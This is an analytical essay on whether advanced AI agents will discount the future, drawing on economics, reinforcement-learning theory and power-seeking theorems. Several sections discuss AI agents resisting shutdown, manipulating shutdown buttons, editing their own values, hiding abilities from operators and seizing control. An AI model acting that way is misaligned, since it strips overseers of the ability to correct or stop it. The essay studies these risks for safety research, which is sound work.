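# Will advanced AI agents be patient? The arguments from instrumental convergence and from selection

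## What patience means for an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. It is patient to the extent that it is willing to give up something now to get more later. Economists call such decisions intertemporal choices, and have studied them in people since 1834, when the Scottish economist John Rae asked why some nations save more than others. Two arguments, one about goals and the other about competition, suggest that advanced AI agents will weigh the far future almost as heavily as the present.

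Suppose an agent can have 10 units of some resource now or 15 in a year, and it takes the 10. It may care less about next year. If it gives an outcome a year away less than two thirds of the weight it gives the same outcome today, 15 later is worth less to it than 10 now. It may instead give next year full weight but doubt that it will be there to collect. If the chance that its operators switch it off first is more than one in three, the expected value of the 15 falls below 10. It may have a good use for the 10, since at a return of 60% a year they would grow to 16 by the time the 15 arrived. Or it may be unable to predict the year ahead well enough to know whether the 15 will come, so it takes the option it understands.

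These agents all make the same choice, but changing their circumstances would tell them apart. The agent that expected a shutdown would switch to the 15 if it were guaranteed to still be running in a year. The investor would switch if the investment were no longer available, and the agent that could not see ahead would switch if it had a reliable forecast. The agent that cares less about next year would still take the 10 in every case. Only this agent has a pure time preference, which means it cares less about an outcome only because the outcome comes later, with its probability and size held fixed.

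*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of research on people, draws much the same line. It uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence and "time preference" for the preference for immediate over delayed utility. Earlier writers had noticed most of the reasons. Rae observed that people in dangerous trades and unhealthy climates save little, and he called sailors and soldiers prodigals. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk thought people discount the future because they imagine their future wants incompletely. In 1937 Paul Samuelson combined all these motives into a single number, the discount rate. Economists adopted his formula almost at once, although he thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as it requires.

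Designers of AI systems also use a single number, the discount factor. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, it makes each future step count for less than the one before. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, describe such agents as impatient by design, and note that designers mostly pick the number for computational convenience. They also point out that a factor of 0.99 per step can mean either that the agent cares 1% less about each further step, or that it cares equally about all steps and faces a 1% chance at each one that everything ends. That chance, per unit of time, is a hazard rate, the rate at which the agent, its goal or its opportunity is lost.

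An agent's effective discount rate is the rate that describes how it behaves, whatever mixture of pure time preference, hazard, growth and poor foresight produces it. An agent is patient if this rate is low. An agent with no pure time preference can therefore still be impatient, like the one that expected to be switched off.

### Discount factors and discount rates

The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent puts on an outcome one period away relative to the same outcome now. The discount rate is how fast the weight on an outcome falls as its delay grows. With a rate of ρ per period, the factor is 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 5% a year gives an annual factor of about 0.952.

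Exponential discounting applies the same factor for every further period, so an outcome k periods away has the weight (1/(1 + ρ))^k. At 5% a year, an outcome a century away keeps 0.76% of its weight, so the agent would give up one unit today only for more than 131 units then. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over such long periods. At 1% a year, the same outcome keeps 37% of its weight.

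Hyperbolic discounting uses a rate that is high for short delays and falls for long ones. A common formula for the weight at delay t is 1/(1 + αt), where α sets how steeply the weight falls at first. With α = 0.05 and t in years, the weight after one year is the same as under 5% exponential discounting, but after a hundred years it is far larger.

| Delay | Exponential, 5% a year | Exponential, 1% a year | Hyperbolic, α = 0.05 |
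|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95.2% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| 10 years | 61.4% | 90.5% | 66.7% |
| 100 years | 0.76% | 37.0% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 years | practically 0 | 0.005% | 2.0% |

People's answers often fit the hyperbolic curve better. Frederick and colleagues report a 1981 survey in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. But when Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, they found no sign that rates keep falling, so the evidence for a steady decline is weaker than these figures suggest.

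The shape of the discount curve matters because it determines whether an agent sticks to its plans. An agent may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting with α = 0.2 per day produces this pattern. Today, the $110 is worth about $15.3 to the agent and the $100 about $14.3, so it prefers the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth about $91.7 and the $100 is worth its full amount, so it prefers the smaller sum. Under exponential discounting at a constant rate, the extra day always reduces the value by the same fraction, so the ranking never changes. Preferences are time-consistent if a plan made today still looks best when the time comes to carry it out. An agent that lacks such preferences and can foresee the reversal has a reason to bind its later self, which a software agent might do by editing its own code.

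How long an agent with a given discount rate waits for a reward depends on how the reward grows. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the rule that the agent should wait while the reward's percentage growth rate is above the discount rate, and collect when the two are equal. If a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year, its percentage growth rate keeps falling, so it is best to collect after 20 years at a discount rate of 5% and after 100 years at 1%. Tannira and Bettencourt also show that slower reward growth looks the same from outside as faster discounting, which makes it difficult to infer an agent's final goals from its behaviour.

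### How far an agent cares and how far it can see

An agent's discount rate is easy to confuse with its goal horizon and its planning horizon, which are also easy to confuse with each other. The goal horizon is how far into the future the agent cares about outcomes, and the planning horizon is how far ahead it can usefully predict and plan. An agent whose goal is to keep a forest alive for a thousand years may be able to forecast only the next ten, while a delivery robot whose only goal is to finish today's round could have a weather model that forecasts well past today. An agent's concern for the future can also stop abruptly at its goal horizon, as the robot's does, whereas exponential discounting only reduces it gradually. Training could create such a cutoff. A model may come to care only about what happens within an episode, the stretch of time over which training rewards or penalises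 its behaviour, or it may acquire goals that reach beyond it.

The "time horizon" in reports of AI progress differs from both quantities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that it is the highest task difficulty at which a system still succeeds about half the time. Researchers express this difficulty as the time a skilled person would need for the task, and the figure had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. A system that can do sixteen hours of human work has some ability to plan, but the time horizon doesn't measure whether the system cares about anything that happens afterwards.

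### The case for patience and the case against

The argument from goals starts from the fact that many goals concern the state of the world, such as eliminating a disease or increasing what a company owns. Such a goal need not specify when it should be achieved, and if it doesn't, the agent has no reason to value success in fifty years less than success today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. If he is right, the agent also has reason to gather resources before spending them. Critics dispute how much follows from this thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent may have several final goals, some of which conflict with preserving itself, so predicting its conduct requires further assumptions about what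 those goals are and how much each one weighs.

In the argument from selection, agents with every degree of patience compete. Those that consume less of what they earn and reinvest the rest grow faster and eventually hold most of the wealth, even if they were rare at the start. The argument requires no premise about what any particular agent wants.

The two arguments support different conclusions. The argument from instrumental convergence, if it works, shows that an agent has no pure time preference, but it leaves open how patiently the agent will behave. Selection acts on behaviour, so it favours agents with a low effective discount rate, whatever their motive. An agent that saves because its designers rewarded thrift does as well under selection as one that saves because it values all years equally.

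Three considerations weigh against both arguments. If the first agent to succeed takes everything, one that waits in order to grow may get nothing. An agent that may be shut down or replaced next month has reason to act before then, however much it cares about the next century. And an agent that cannot foresee the effects of its actions beyond a few weeks cannot tell which action would serve its more distant aims. Each of these could make an agent act hastily without changing its final goals.

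### What depends on the answer

An agent's patience matters for human control. Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under conditions he describes as innocuous-seeming, more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate their own shutdown buttons. An agent that values later years highly will give up more now to influence what happens in them.

Patience can also improve how agents treat one another. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Here, cooperating means leaving the other player's holdings alone, and defecting means taking what one can. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose the two play repeatedly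 and each follows a policy of permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other defects once and defecting in every round after that.

With a discount factor β per round, cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3β + 3β² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − β). Defecting today brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + β/(1 − β). Cooperation is worth at least as much when

β ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

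At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At 0.4 the values are 5 and about 5.7, and cooperation breaks down. The effective factor also depends on the chance of another round, so two agents with no pure time preference would still fall below the threshold of 0.5 if each round had a 60% chance of being their last. The length of a round matters too. If the agents meet daily, even extremely impatient ones would reach 0.5, but if an opportunity to grab comes once in ten years, reaching it requires an annual discount rate no higher than about 7%.

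Experiments with people support the calculation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which chance decided after each round whether the game continued. A higher probability of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play, and the size of the effect came close to what the theory predicts. But a high discount factor makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, because players who expect each other to defect forever still do best by defecting, whatever the discount factor. More generally, Benoît and Krishna (1996) note in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that when the future matters enough to the players, the set of equilibrium outcomes is typically almost unrestricted.

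Patience can also make conflict worse. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) finds, in a model of conflict over time, that agents waste more resources on fighting the more they value the future, because today's winnings compound.

An example shows how this can happen even when a settlement is available. Two equals share an income of 10 a year, and each spends 1 of its 5 on arms to deter the other, which leaves 4. If they fight instead, both get nothing this year, but each has an even chance of winning and taking all 10 every year after that, with no need for arms. Settlement is worth 4/(1 − β) to each side and war 5β/(1 − β), so war is worth more when the discount factor β exceeds 0.8. A discount factor of 0.9, which comfortably sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, therefore leads to war here.

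McBride and Skaperdas (2009) attribute the reversal to two features in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*. The rivals cannot sign a binding long-term agreement to disarm, and fighting now changes their future relative strength in a way that settling would not. Peace in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on the threat of retaliation, and a rival that has been eliminated cannot retaliate. In their laboratory experiment, subjects chose between a certain payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict, and they chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue. So whether patient agents would respect the holdings of others depends a good deal on whether an agent that has lost its holdings could still retaliate.

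## An agent with goals about the world: has it any reason to discount the future?

Suppose a company gives an AI system the goal of producing as many paperclips as possible, and doesn't say when. A paperclip produced in 2090 counts for exactly as much as one produced today. If the system can turn its steel into a thousand paperclips now, or into a factory that will make a million over the next sixty years, the factory serves the goal better. The argument from goals generalises from cases like this:

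1. The agent's final goal concerns states of the world, such as how many paperclips it produces.
2. The description of the goal contains no date and no bonus for early success.
3. Anything that makes waiting risky or expensive belongs in the agent's forecasts, not in its values.
4. So nothing in the goal favours sooner over later, and the agent has no pure time preference.

Such an agent can still be in a hurry. If it wants as little illness as possible over all time, it will prefer to eliminate a disease in 10 years rather than 50, because that prevents 40 years of illness. It will prefer this even if it cares equally about illness in every year. An agent that only wants the disease gone eventually would be indifferent between the two dates, as long as both outcomes were equally certain.

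The theory of reward-maximising agents supports the claim that risk belongs in the forecasts. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) repeats a point from earlier work that an agent needs no separate discount function, because a model of its environment can already contain the risks of delay and any advantage of early consumption. Adding a discount can count the same risk twice. An agent that faces a 5% chance of shutdown each year should give next year's gains a weight of 0.95. If its designers also build in a 5% discount for that danger, the weight drops to about 0.90. If the agent later makes backup copies that cut the risk to 1%, its forecasts will reflect the change, but the built-in discount will stay at 5%.

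Real agents may not keep their values separate from their forecasts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future* suggests that learning may turn a preference that began as a means into one that feels like an end. An agent that learned to hurry because its early environment was dangerous might keep hurrying in a safe one.

People also argue against discounting on moral grounds, since it seems unfair to give someone's suffering less weight because of when it happens. That may be right, but it doesn't support a prediction about how AI agents will behave, because a machine could understand the argument perfectly and not be moved by it.

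### What Omohundro and Bostrom assume about time

Early work on AI motivation mostly took patience for granted. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that without special precautions even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous, because it would resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published talk on the paper, he explains that a system that improves its own algorithms will perform better "forever", so it has a strong motive to improve them. He doesn't mention discounting, although the value of performing better forever depends on how much the system discounts the future.

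Suppose a robot plays one game a day and values each game at 1. If its operators shut it down tonight, it loses all the games from tomorrow onwards. With a discount factor of γ per day, those games are worth γ/(1 − γ) to it, which is 99 games if γ is 0.99 and one game if γ is 0.5. So even a robot with a factor of 0.5 would resist shutdown if resisting meant giving up less than one game's worth of value.

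The robot might also be offered an upgrade that stops it playing today and tomorrow but lets it play two games a day from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would give up 1.99 discounted games and gain 98. At 0.5 it would give up 1.5 and gain only 0.5, so it would decline. A robot can still have reason to protect itself when it is much too impatient to invest in self-improvement.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more explicit about time. He derives self-preservation for an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future", because an agent that still exists later can help achieve the goal. An agent that cares only about the next minute has no such reason to survive beyond it. Bostrom also lists reasons why a superintelligent singleton (an agent with no serious rivals) might leave a useful technology undeveloped, including a discount rate so high that it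 "strongly discourages investment".

In the next footnote, however, Bostrom argues that ordinary exponential discounting would not stop such an agent from expanding through space. Discounting reduces the present value of resources that arrive far in the future, but also that of the resources used to obtain them. An agent that considers sending out one more probe in 100 million years should discount both the probe and what it will bring in, and Bostrom says the two shrink by the same factor, "modulo a constant factor".

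That constant factor can decide the matter. Suppose a probe costs 1 at launch and returns 10 after T years. At a continuous discount rate of 5% a year, the return is worth 10e^(−0.05T) at the time of launch. This exceeds the cost only if

T < ln 10 / 0.05 ≈ 46 years.

If the agent plans the launch for s years from now, it multiplies the value of both the resources spent and the return by e^(−0.05s), so the launch date doesn't affect whether the probe is worth launching, as Bostrom says. His footnote shows that an agent that finds a probe worth launching today will find an identical one worth launching in 100 million years. But whether today's probe is worth launching depends on the discount rate, the size of the return and the wait between spending the resources and getting the return.

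| Discount rate (continuous) | Longest wait for a return of 10 times the cost | Longest wait for a return of 1,000 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 230 years | 691 years |
| 5% a year | 46 years | 138 years |
| 20% a year | 12 years | 35 years |
| 100% a year | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |

The nearest star is a little over four light-years away, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs about 42 years to get there. At a discount rate of 5%, the trip is just worthwhile if it returns ten times the resources spent on it. An agent that values resources wherever they are can launch the next probe from that star on similar terms, and carry on across the galaxy. Bostrom thinks that even an agent that cares only about its home planet would have reason to harvest the cosmos, for instance to build better defences. But that agent must also wait for the resources to come back.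 From 100 light-years away the round trip takes at least 200 years, and at 5% the return would have to be about 22,000 times the resources spent. Every further 100 light-years multiplies the required return by another 22,000, so discounting limits how far this agent will go.

*Rationalists don’t care about the future* reaches a gloomier result. It imagines a civilisation that spreads through the disc of the Milky Way at the speed of light, so the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the square of time, while the value of using a star for a year halves every ten years. The exponential decline eventually outweighs the growth. It claims that the first ten years contain about 97% of all the value, but that is the share that comes after them. The first decade contains about 3%, and everything after the first century another 3%. Most of the value lies between ten and a hundred years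 out, so the general conclusion still holds with a century in place of a decade.

The two calculations are compatible because the post is about how much the distant future matters to an agent now, while Bostrom's footnote is about whether the next step is worth taking. An agent that cares nothing about the year 10,000 could still cross the galaxy in 40-year steps if each step was worthwhile at the time. The post also raises the possibility that a software agent would discount by the time it experiences rather than by the calendar. If it thinks 100 times as fast as a person and discounts at 5% per subjective year, it gives an outcome one calendar year away less than 1% of the weight it would give the same outcome today.

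### Is patience a premise or a conclusion?

In the same paper, Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This is a problem for the argument that advanced agents will be patient, because how much weight an agent gives to the future is part of its final goals. If the thesis is right, there could be a superintelligence whose concern for an outcome halves with each day of delay.

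Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational, but insists that he could be excellent at prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. If a highly intelligent agent can be indifferent to future Tuesdays, it can surely also care very little about what happens next year.

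Omohundro's argument for goal preservation suggests that a clever agent that noticed its own impatience would not cure it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) restates the argument as follows: a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. For example, an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5 per day might have a choice between 10 units on day 10 and 15 units on day 11. Today it values the 10 units at 0.0098 and the 15 at 0.0073. It therefore wants its later self to take the 10, and by its present standards it would be a mistake to become patient enough to wait for the 15.

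But an impatient agent would not fight hard to stay impatient. Becoming patient would lose it only about 0.0024 units in today's terms, so it would give up almost nothing to stop someone else from making it patient. A patient agent would sacrifice a lot to prevent the opposite change, because it cares about what its later self will do. If programmers or accidents occasionally alter discount rates, changes towards patience should therefore be harder to reverse than changes away from it. This is a reason to expect some drift towards patience, but only if something keeps altering discount rates, and the agent's intelligence doesn't do that.

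Instrumental convergence therefore seems to assume patience. Bostrom's reasons for gathering resources apply to a wide range of goals if the agent is patient, but many of them fail otherwise. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) quotes the engineer Eric Drexler making the general point that if any level of intelligence can serve any goal, some superintelligent systems will have goals for which the usual instrumental subgoals "would offer no value". He has in mind systems that perform tasks of limited duration, for which longer-term subgoals would only waste resources.

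Two recent papers put related limits on the instrumental convergence thesis. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that Bostrom moves from the claim that certain means would make many goals more likely to succeed to the claim that many agents will pursue those means. Saving might be the best way to get a million paperclips, but an agent that discounts steeply or has competing aims might not save. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. The choice between 10 units now and 15 in a year illustrates this problem, since which option gives more power depends on when the agent wants to use it. He thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining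 absolute or near-absolute power.

The strength of the orthogonality objection depends on which version of the thesis it uses. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a weak version, in which each combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, from a strong one, in which each combination is possible in every environment. The weak version is enough to show that an impatient superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't rule out environments in which such an agent would change its goals. Bostrom himself allows that an agent might adopt new final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. If trading partners offered good terms today only to agents that visibly valued the future, even a very impatient agent might make itself patient to get them.

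### Does a goal lack a time limit by default?

Defenders of the argument can grant all this and reply that impatience is possible but unlikely, because a goal will lack a time limit or discount rate unless something adds one. The goal "as many paperclips as possible" is already complete. Adding "each counting 5% less for every year of delay" makes it longer and requires somebody to choose the 5%. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical study of ideal learning agents, gives this reply some support. Every scheme that reduces the weight of later rewards introduces a time scale, and with a constant discount factor that time scale is arbitrary.

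But designers have good reasons to make an agent discount the future. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that could live for ever may face infinite totals if it adds up its rewards, and then it can't compare its plans. Even when the totals are finite, there may be no best plan. In one of their examples, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after and so on, always rising but never reaching 1. An agent with no discounting and no deadline always does better by waiting one more step. If it follows that reasoning each time, it never collects anything. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* summarizes the problem as "Immortal agents are lazy." With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent takes the 3/4 at the third opportunity.

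Discounting is one way to avoid this problem. Another is to give the agent a known lifetime. Lattimore and Hutter mention a third, considering only environments whose expected rewards shrink fast enough. The physical universe may help with this. Bostrom expects the accelerating expansion of space to put remote resources permanently out of reach, so an agent that wanted as much as possible would not gain by waiting for ever. It might still wait a very long time before using what it had gathered.

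A goal can also be short-lived without mentioning time. "Answer this question" has no date in it, but once the agent has answered, it has nothing left to pursue. Simplicity counts against a discount rate only among goals that already extend into the future, like the paperclip goal, and it gives no reason to expect goals of that kind. The default reply is therefore best understood as a guess about what designers and training tend to produce, so the evidence on training bears on it more than the logic of goals does.

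### Agents that disagree with their later selves

The impatient agents discussed so far discount exponentially, so their plans stay the same as time passes. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, accuse other theorists of assuming without argument that the plans of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad human-level abilities or better, will also stay the same. They consider an agent that weights an outcome t days away by 1/(1 + t).

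Given the same choice as before, 10 units on day 10 or 15 on day 11, this agent changes its mind, like the hyperbolic discounter that chose between $100 and $110. On day 0 it prefers the 15 (worth 1.25, against 0.91 for the 10), but on day 10 it takes the 10.

Miller and Yampolskiy show how an agent that can edit its own values might prevent this by changing the weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the edit. On day 10 the agent then gives that day a weight of 1/11 and the next day 1/12, as it did on day 0, so it waits for the 15. The agent changes its formula so that it will keep acting on its present valuations, which is consistent with Omohundro's rule that agents preserve their goals, even though the formula itself changes.

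The edit doesn't make the agent more patient today, but its later behavior does change. If it is offered a choice on day 0 between 10 now and 15 tomorrow, it still takes the 10. The table gives the weight of tomorrow relative to today for three agents that all start at one half.

| Day | Exponential agent | Hyperbolic agent, unedited | Hyperbolic agent, edited on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
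| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.990 |
| 3,650 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9997 |

A century after the edit, the third agent behaves as if it discounted at about 1% a year. On day 0 it already regarded two neighbouring days a century away as almost equally important, and the edit holds it to that view. The exponential agent would refuse any such change. So self-modification makes an agent consistent, but makes it patient later only if its original discount curve was flat at long delays. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a similar effect, in which the agent's effective horizon grows in proportion to its age if the weights fall as a power of the date.

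*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports simulations of software agents with different discount functions. Hyperbolic discounting could make an agent procrastinate. Under power discounting, an agent's horizon grew over time, which changed when it chose to collect distant rewards.

Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which agents keep to their plans. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent gives, at time k, to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant α(k) such that

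d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

The condition is that the relative importance of any two dates stays the same as the agent gets older. An agent that cares equally about everything up to 2050 and about nothing afterwards meets it. An agent that always cares only about the current step and the next one does not. With the rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, it plans at every step to collect at the next, and so gets nothing. An agent that measures all delays from the present and uses the same curve at every age needs an exponential curve to meet the condition, but one that attaches its weights to calendar dates can use a curve of any shape, including a flat one.

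This result weakens one of Miller and Yampolskiy's main claims. They correctly observe that economists call an agent rational if it acts on preferences that are complete, reflexive and transitive, and that such an agent can still disagree with its later self. They then consider where an AGI's values might come from. Its programmers might choose them, and Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to choose time-consistent ones. The AGI might take its values from human brains and inherit human inconsistency. Or its values might emerge unpredictably from its code, in which case they say the values would "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are.

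But counting the possible discount functions doesn't tell us how likely each one is. The count also assumes that the agent measures delays from the present, and an agent that simply wants as many paperclips as possible has no discount function that could make it inconsistent. Miller and Yampolskiy themselves point out that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, which is consistent. Their claim that rationality alone does not guarantee consistency is better supported.

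An inconsistent agent might also have reasons not to edit itself. Its designers may have blocked changes to its values, or it may dislike such changes for their own sake. It could bind its later self in other ways, for example by making that self less intelligent or giving it poor information. It might postpone the edit to hide its abilities from its operators. Time dilation also complicates the edit, because a copy of the agent sent on a fast journey will return having counted fewer days than the agent has.

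Miller and Yampolskiy's remaining reason is that the expansion of the universe could carry resources out of the agent's reach during even the few nanoseconds an edit takes. This agent is extremely impatient in the short run, halving the value of a reward after one day, but it also cares a great deal about the far future, because the weights 1/(1 + t) fall so slowly at long delays that their sum is infinite. The days of the first century have a combined weight of about 11, and those of the following 10 billion years about 18.

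### Proposals to make AIs impatient on purpose

If patience is optional, designers could leave it out. In online debates around 2010 and 2011, some participants proposed building AIs with steep discount rates so that people could keep control of them. They reasoned that an agent with a very low rate is hard to control through market incentives, whereas an impatient one spends what it earns and has to keep trading. They also suggested making AIs want something that only people can provide, even just praise, and discount it sharply. The AI would then avoid displeasing people today, even if displeasing them would bring it more praise later.

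Their opponents thought that bargaining with a more capable machine would fail at any discount rate, since the machine would soon have all the bargaining power. They expected a superintelligence that wanted praise or feared punishment to find a way to take control of the source of both. They preferred to specify what the machine should want and let it work out how much to allow for risk and delay.

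The proposal has some advantages. Lattimore and Hutter mention that explicit discounting lets whoever controls the agent adjust how short-sighted it is. The chess robot with a discount factor of 0.5 would sacrifice at most one game to avoid shutdown, while the patient one would sacrifice up to 99. An impatient agent also has little stake in what its later self values, so it should put up little resistance when its operators correct its goals, though it would resist anyone else just as little.

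A designer would need to choose the shape of the discount curve carefully. If the designer copied the hyperbolic discounting that people show and let the agent edit its own values, the result could be an agent that was impatient in testing and grew steadily more patient in use. Exponential discounting avoids this, but it makes the agent give little weight to lasting damage. At a rate of 50% a year, the agent would accept a loss of 3,000 units in 20 years for a gain of one unit today.

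Impatience also makes an agent less useful. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, so an AI with a horizon of a week will do badly at work that takes a year to produce results. Companies that want such work done have a reason to lower its discount rate. A steep annual rate also doesn't restrain an agent that can get what it wants quickly. At 50% a year, a reward that arrives tomorrow loses only about 0.1% of its value, so the discount would hardly deter an agent that could seize control in a day.

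## Power-seeking theorems and the discount factor they assume

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is informal and doesn't specify how patient an agent must be before gathering power is worthwhile. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the thesis in a mathematical setting where the discount factor can vary.

Their setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each state has a reward that the agent collects whenever it is there, discounted by a factor of γ per step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total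 of discounted rewards. Such models usually represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

Turner and colleagues fix the states and actions, leave the rewards open, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. To make "most" precise, they take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if it is better than the alternative under at least as many of these reassignments as it is worse.

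The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose that going right gives the agent all the options that going left does, except that the states have different names, and also opens some further possibilities. Whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts makes right the better choice. Every reward function that makes left better therefore has a partner that makes right better, so left can never be the better choice for a majority of reward functions.

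Power, in this theory, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the best discounted total the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2. A state that leads directly to a choice of three terminal states has a power of 3/4, because that is the expected value of the largest of three draws.

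### Which results need a patient agent

Some of the theorems hold for every discount factor γ, but they require a close match between the agent's options. The theorems with looser conditions hold only when γ is exactly 1.

| Result, for most reward functions | Discount factor | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| A state with more options has more power | Any, from 0 to 1 | The options at one state must include a step-by-step copy of those at the other |
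| An action that keeps more options open leads to more power and is optimal | Any, from 0 to 1 | The same, for the options that follow each action |
| A state with more possible long-run outcomes has more power | Exactly 1 | Only the long-run outcomes |
| Optimal policies end up in the larger of two separate sets of long-run outcomes | Exactly 1 | Only the long-run outcomes |
| Optimal policies avoid ending up in any one given state for ever | Exactly 1 | Nothing, if the agent could also stay somewhere else |

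At γ = 1 the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so temporary gains and losses don't affect its choices. It would accept a thousand bad steps to reach a slightly better final state. The argument about shutdown depends on this very strong form of patience. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of other states in which the player could end up. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour staying alive, but their proof is for an agent that maximises average reward.

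They extend part of this to slightly less patient agents. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment. They leave the corresponding question about which actions are optimal to future work. They conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

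This restriction is easy to overlook. Thorstad's critique *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives a small example in which an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and claims that most reward functions rank shutdown last at any discount factor. But the agent can shut down in one step, whereas in either room it must first pass through an entrance where it cannot stay. The options don't match step by step, so the theorem for all discount factors doesn't cover the comparison with shutdown.

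### Two doors

A simple example shows how much the extra step can matter. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door opens onto a room, where the agent will stay forever. The right door opens onto a corridor with no reward, and one step later the agent chooses one of three rooms and stays there forever. Each room gives a fixed reward at every step, and the four rewards are independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The agent knows all four rewards in advance.

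Write L for the reward in the left room and M for the best of the three on the right. Going left is worth γL + γ²L + …, or γL/(1 − γ). Going right pays nothing at the first step and M from then on, so it is worth γ²M/(1 − γ). Right is better when

γM > L.

Because L is uniform, the chance that it falls below γM is γM. The average of M is 3/4, so right is optimal with probability 0.75γ. This is 75% at γ = 1 and 37.5% at γ = 0.5. Right is more likely than not to be optimal only if γ is above 2/3.

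The corridor has a power of 3/4 at every discount factor, and the left room has a power of 1/2. Going right is the power-seeking action even at γ = 0.5, but most agents go left because the extra power isn't worth the wait.

Patience matters here because the corridor pays nothing, while the rooms pay random rewards. If the left room were also behind a corridor that paid nothing, both sides would have the same delay and the discount factor would make no difference. If only the right side had a corridor, but it paid a random reward like the rooms do, going right would be optimal with probability 0.5 + 0.25γ, which is above one half for any γ above 0.

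| Discount factor | Worthless corridor on the right | Corridor with a random reward on the right | Worthless corridors on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 52.5% | 75% |

So even an impatient agent has reason to take power that requires no sacrifice. It needs patience when it has to give something up first, such as the paperclips it could have made while it was building a factory.

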